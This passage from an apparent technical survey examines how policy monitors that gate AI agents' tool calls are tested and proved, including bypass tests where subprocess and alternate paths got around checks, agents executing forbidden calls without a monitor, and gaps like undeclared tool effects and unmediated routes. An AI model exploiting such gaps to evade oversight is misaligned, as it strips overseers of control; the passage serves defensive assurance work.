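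The OBPE team started its benchmark only after the released code had passed this suite, but the suite missed the fault in the simulated products that affected 116 trials. The fault was in the component that evaluated queries after OBPE had joined the agent's filter with the policy's, a path the suite didn't cover. In 65 of those trials, the resulting filter was too broad. Mutation testing can show that a suite detects faults in the code it exercises, but it can't identify code the suite never reaches.

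Li and colleagues ran this kind of on-and-off comparison in SpecHarness, a system that records which requirements an agent has met and cancels a record when something it depended on changes, much as a new policy version cancels a verdict. Across 248 such changes, SpecHarness invalidated all 595 affected records with cancellation switched on, but outdated evidence remained usable after every change with it switched off.

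A team can also mutate its policy, changing it deliberately to see whether its tests detect the change. *Agenra* reports 67 systematic changes to test policies, of which seven didn't parse. Its analysis found only forbidden executions in five, only lost workflows in 22, and both in two. The remaining 31 didn't change the verdicts. Some of those 31 may have been harmless, but a test suite with only a few questions will probably miss many policy edits.

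### What two test runs found

Wu and colleagues tested their reference program for EBL-Core on 34 fixed inputs, some valid and others with a malformed field, a broken policy rule or missing evidence. For each input, the program had to return the expected decision and reason, and a separate verifier had to reach the same result. They report that all 34 cases passed, as did 15 checks on what happens after a decision, such as changing the action, issuing a grant from a denial, or using an expired grant.

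The next tests covered simultaneous requests. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded every time. In another 100 trials, one request tried to use a grant while another revoked it. Either request could take effect first, but no transfer could follow a revocation. All 100 trials met this requirement.

The most useful result may be a disagreement found during development. The program and the verifier gave different reasons for rejecting a transfer with an empty target, because the rules didn't specify whether this was a malformed request or a departure from the user's intent. The team then made both follow the declared format. However, both use the same code to encode and hash actions, so if that code gave a $40 refund and a $4,000 refund the same hash, presumably neither would detect the error. Tests inside a single program also can't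 show what two data centres with separate databases would do.

In the closure tests for SpecHarness, Li and colleagues looked for ways around a check. They tried 1,628 actions on parts of the system that they hoped to declare free of bypasses.

| Kind of attempt | Cases | Bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 220 | 0 |
| Malformed proposal | 220 | 0 |
| Token with the wrong scope | 220 | 0 |
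| Outdated token | 220 | 0 |
| Alternate path | 176 | 2 |
| Path handling | 264 | 3 |
| Subprocess | 132 | 4 |
| Fallback path | 176 | 2 |

The 880 cases in the first four rows produced no bypass. All 11 bypasses came from the other 748 cases, and the rate was highest for subprocesses, at 3%. Developers can easily think of bad tokens and write checks for them, but they are more likely to overlook a subprocess that has the same effect as a protected action. This suggests that the shop should put more effort into versions of the direct-call test than into new kinds of invalid verdict.

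Li and colleagues excluded the affected paths from their guarantee and report that no known bypass remained in the rest. That was sensible, but a shop can't exclude the payment company, so it has to close the route and run the test again.

They also tested each validator, a small program that decides whether an agent has met a requirement, on valid cases, violations, malformed inputs and failures of the component that supplies its evidence. For one of their two benchmarks, 1,929 of 1,946 cases produced the expected result. A validator had to pass all its cases before it could block anything, and 250 of 278 did.

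### At each release and in production

The shop should run its tests before every release, including any new policy version, new tool, changed network rule or update to the agent's runtime. Kodathala's gateway ran the same software when it stopped every attack as when the agent's built-in tools bypassed it, so testing the code alone would have missed the difference. The tests need to run on a copy of the production configuration, and a test that didn't run should block the release, as a failed one does.

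Widening a permission can unexpectedly block a legitimate workflow and allow a forbidden one. *Agenra* gives the example of an agent that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. Its policy lists a permission for B and then one for A, and the monitor uses up the first that fits. Suppose someone widens the first permission to cover either object. If the agent then deletes A first, it uses up the wider permission and can no longer delete B. But it can delete A a second time, because the second permission is still unused.

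The *Agenra* tool can certify that a change keeps every old workflow intact. Of 51 changes that the developers wrote, it certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. But in an application that could send a report only once, raising the limit to two kept every old workflow intact and also allowed a second approved send. If a shop raised its refund limit in the same way and reran only the refunds it already permitted, every test would pass.

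Some changes happen without a release. In Copilot Studio, two kinds of log event stopped appearing consistently within weeks of Microsoft's fix. The shop therefore also needs to run tests in production, using probe actions that would do no harm if they succeeded.

The shop could buy an item from itself with its own card to create a real order. Every hour, a small program sends the executor a request to refund one cent on this order without a verdict. The executor should reject it. If the refund appears in the payment company's list, an alarm goes off and the shop stops automatic refunds until someone finds the gap. The shop loses nothing because the cent goes back to its own card.

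The probe has to use a real order. If the order number were invented, the payment company would reject the refund even if the executor had no checks, and the probe would still pass. The executor shouldn't be able to recognize a probe, either. If a developer added an exception for probe orders to reduce clutter in the log, the probe would test only that exception. The shop should also send a one-cent refund with a valid verdict each day to confirm that the route still works.

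Probes can also test reconciliation. An authorized employee issues a one-cent refund by hand, without a verdict, and the next comparison should report it. If it doesn't, the shop knows that its reconciliation isn't working.

Some tests shouldn't be run in production. Stopping the decision point would delay real customers, and presenting the same verdict 32 times might lead the payment company to block the account. A test environment is good enough for both tests.

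### How much a run without failures shows

In the test by Yuan and colleagues, AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks. One might conclude that attacks on it never succeed. But suppose an attack gets through with probability p. The chance that 48 independent, randomly chosen attacks all fail is (1 − p)⁴⁸. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 0.06

Even if a random sample of 48 attacks all failed, the true success rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attacks without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. With a thousand refund requests a month, a rate of 0.1% would still mean one bypass a month on average.

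For security tests, even these figures are too optimistic. The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the system will face, but Yuan and colleagues selected their 48 attacks, and a real attacker chooses whatever works. Selection also matters in SpecHarness, where the formula would put the attack success rate below about 1.4% based on the 220 attempts with outdated tokens, but subprocess attempts on the same system succeeded 3% of the time.

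If a check always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating the changed-amount test adds no evidence beyond the first run. Repeating a race test can add evidence, because the timing varies from run to run. But 100 clean races are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, and that figure applies only to similar timing on a similar machine. EBL-Core's reference program uses a lock that lets only one request at a time change a grant. The lock is better evidence than the 100 races because it rules out double use whatever the timing.

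### Searching the code for missing checks

An argument that covers every case, as the lock does, is a small proof. Researchers have tried to get the same kind of assurance for whole programs with static analysis, which examines code without running it. A test of refunds may never trigger the code that handles a full disk, but static analysis can still examine it.

*Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* by Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) is an early study of this problem. It examined Linux Security Modules, a framework for placing authorization checks at many points in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Developers had to place each check by hand, and a missing one would leave an operation unprotected.

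The researchers labeled the kernel's important objects, such as open files, "unchecked". An authorization check changed the label to "checked", and sensitive operations accepted only checked objects. The analysis tool, CQUAL, then reported places where an unchecked object could reach a sensitive operation.

This turned up several possible flaws, and the researchers demonstrated that one was exploitable. The kernel checked an open file, then looked it up again by its number before acting on it. Another thread of the same program could replace the file between the two steps, so the kernel could act on a file it hadn't checked. Every ordinary test would have passed, because the check was there and ran at the right time.

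The labels show only that some check took place on the object, not that it was the right check for that operation or that the policy behind it was correct. The tool also reports only on sensitive operations that people have listed, so the result depends on that list being complete.

The shop could apply the same idea without special tools by using a language with strict types. The function that sends a payment would accept only a value of type "approved refund", and only the code that verifies verdicts could create one. A developer who tried to pay an ordinary refund request would get an error before the program ran. This works only within one program, and the administrator's script is a different program with its own key, so no analysis of the executor's code would find it.

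### Decision code with a mathematical proof

Lean is a programming language in which developers can also write mathematical proofs. A small checker verifies every step of each proof. Two research groups have used Lean for the part of a policy layer that decides whether a call may run.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, describe a monitor whose policies can refer to the current state and to past events. A rule might require that the agent has looked up an order before changing it, or that a customer has confirmed this exact change. LeanGuard decides as follows:

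allow ⟺ some permit holds ∧ every requirement holds ∧ no prohibition holds ∧ no evaluation error

The last condition addresses a problem that also arises in FORGE, where a missing fact can cause an action to be allowed. LeanGuard treats missing data as an error and denies the call.

Sankar and colleagues separately defined what each kind of rule means, using a standard logic for statements about time. They then proved that the program's decisions match this definition for every possible history. No test suite could establish that, because there are infinitely many histories. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so they add no delay to a call. A script also rejects any theorem that relies on "sorry", which Lean programmers write in place of an unfinished proof.

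In trials on τ²-bench with five Qwen models, agents without the monitor executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids. Agents with the monitor executed no forbidden calls and none of the 1,702 calls it rejected. This confirms that the surrounding software enforced the monitor's verdicts. It doesn't test whether the policy forbids the right calls, since the same policy defined which calls counted as forbidden.

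A model acting as judge compared the agents' calls with the original written rules. It flagged 9.7% of runs without the monitor and still flagged 6.5% with the monitor and feedback. The judge was sometimes wrong, but a review of 88 flagged runs also found requirements missing from the Lean policy and confirmations recorded by mistake. The mistaken confirmations came from a model that simulated the screen on which a customer confirms a change. In these cases, LeanGuard found the required confirmation and allowed the call. The proof held for each of these decisions, but it doesn't cover how confirmations are created.

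LeanGuard's guarantee depends mainly on two conditions: the software that reports the state of the world to LeanGuard must report it faithfully, and every consequential call must pass through the monitor. If a company installed LeanGuard but forgot to route a nightly job through the monitor, the proved decision procedure would never check that job's calls.

*Agenra* applies its proofs to the code that runs. Some are checked in Lean and others are written out on paper. One result is close to what the shop needs. A call that requires approval runs only after the policy has allowed it and it has used up an unused approval for exactly that operation and those arguments. Each approval leads to at most one call, even if the tool then fails.

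The result assumes complete mediation and a system that handles one call at a time. The Python code around the Lean core also has to work correctly, since it translates the policy, passes each call to Lean and then invokes the tool. If Lean approves a refund of $40 and a mistake in the Python code sends $400, the theorem doesn't apply. The barrier that keeps an agent from changing the policy is also inside the Python process, and *Agenra* acknowledges that the barrier doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. Like a hook, it offers little protection against an agent that can run its own scripts in that process.

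The proofs assume that each tool's declared list of effects is complete, so they don't rule out effects missing from the list. In one experiment, the developers registered a tool that deletes several objects at once, but declared only some of its effects. The monitor approved the declared effects and let the tool run, and the tool also deleted an undeclared object. In the shop, the refund tool that also sends the customer's details to a courier would cause the same problem if its declaration mentioned only the refund.

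*Agenra* also describes a method that falls between testing and proof. Given a list of possible calls and results, its analyser tries every sequence up to a chosen length, using the same Lean functions that run in production. *Agenra* includes a proof that this search misses nothing within the limit. For the shop, the analyser could rule out every way of getting two refunds on one order in, say, four calls, provided the list includes everything the payment company might return. The number of sequences grows quickly with length, so searching longer workflows soon takes too much computation.

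Neither Lean project proves that every call reaches the verified code. Wu and colleagues want anyone who makes a security claim about a deployment to state which effects it protects, which components can cause them, where those components check the grant, which components and keys they trust, and which other routes they have excluded. The shop can turn each excluded route into a version of the direct-call test and run it at every release, but it still has to keep the list of routes current. If a colleague gives a new program the payment key next month, Lean will still accept every proof, and the new program will be able to issue refunds without a verdict.
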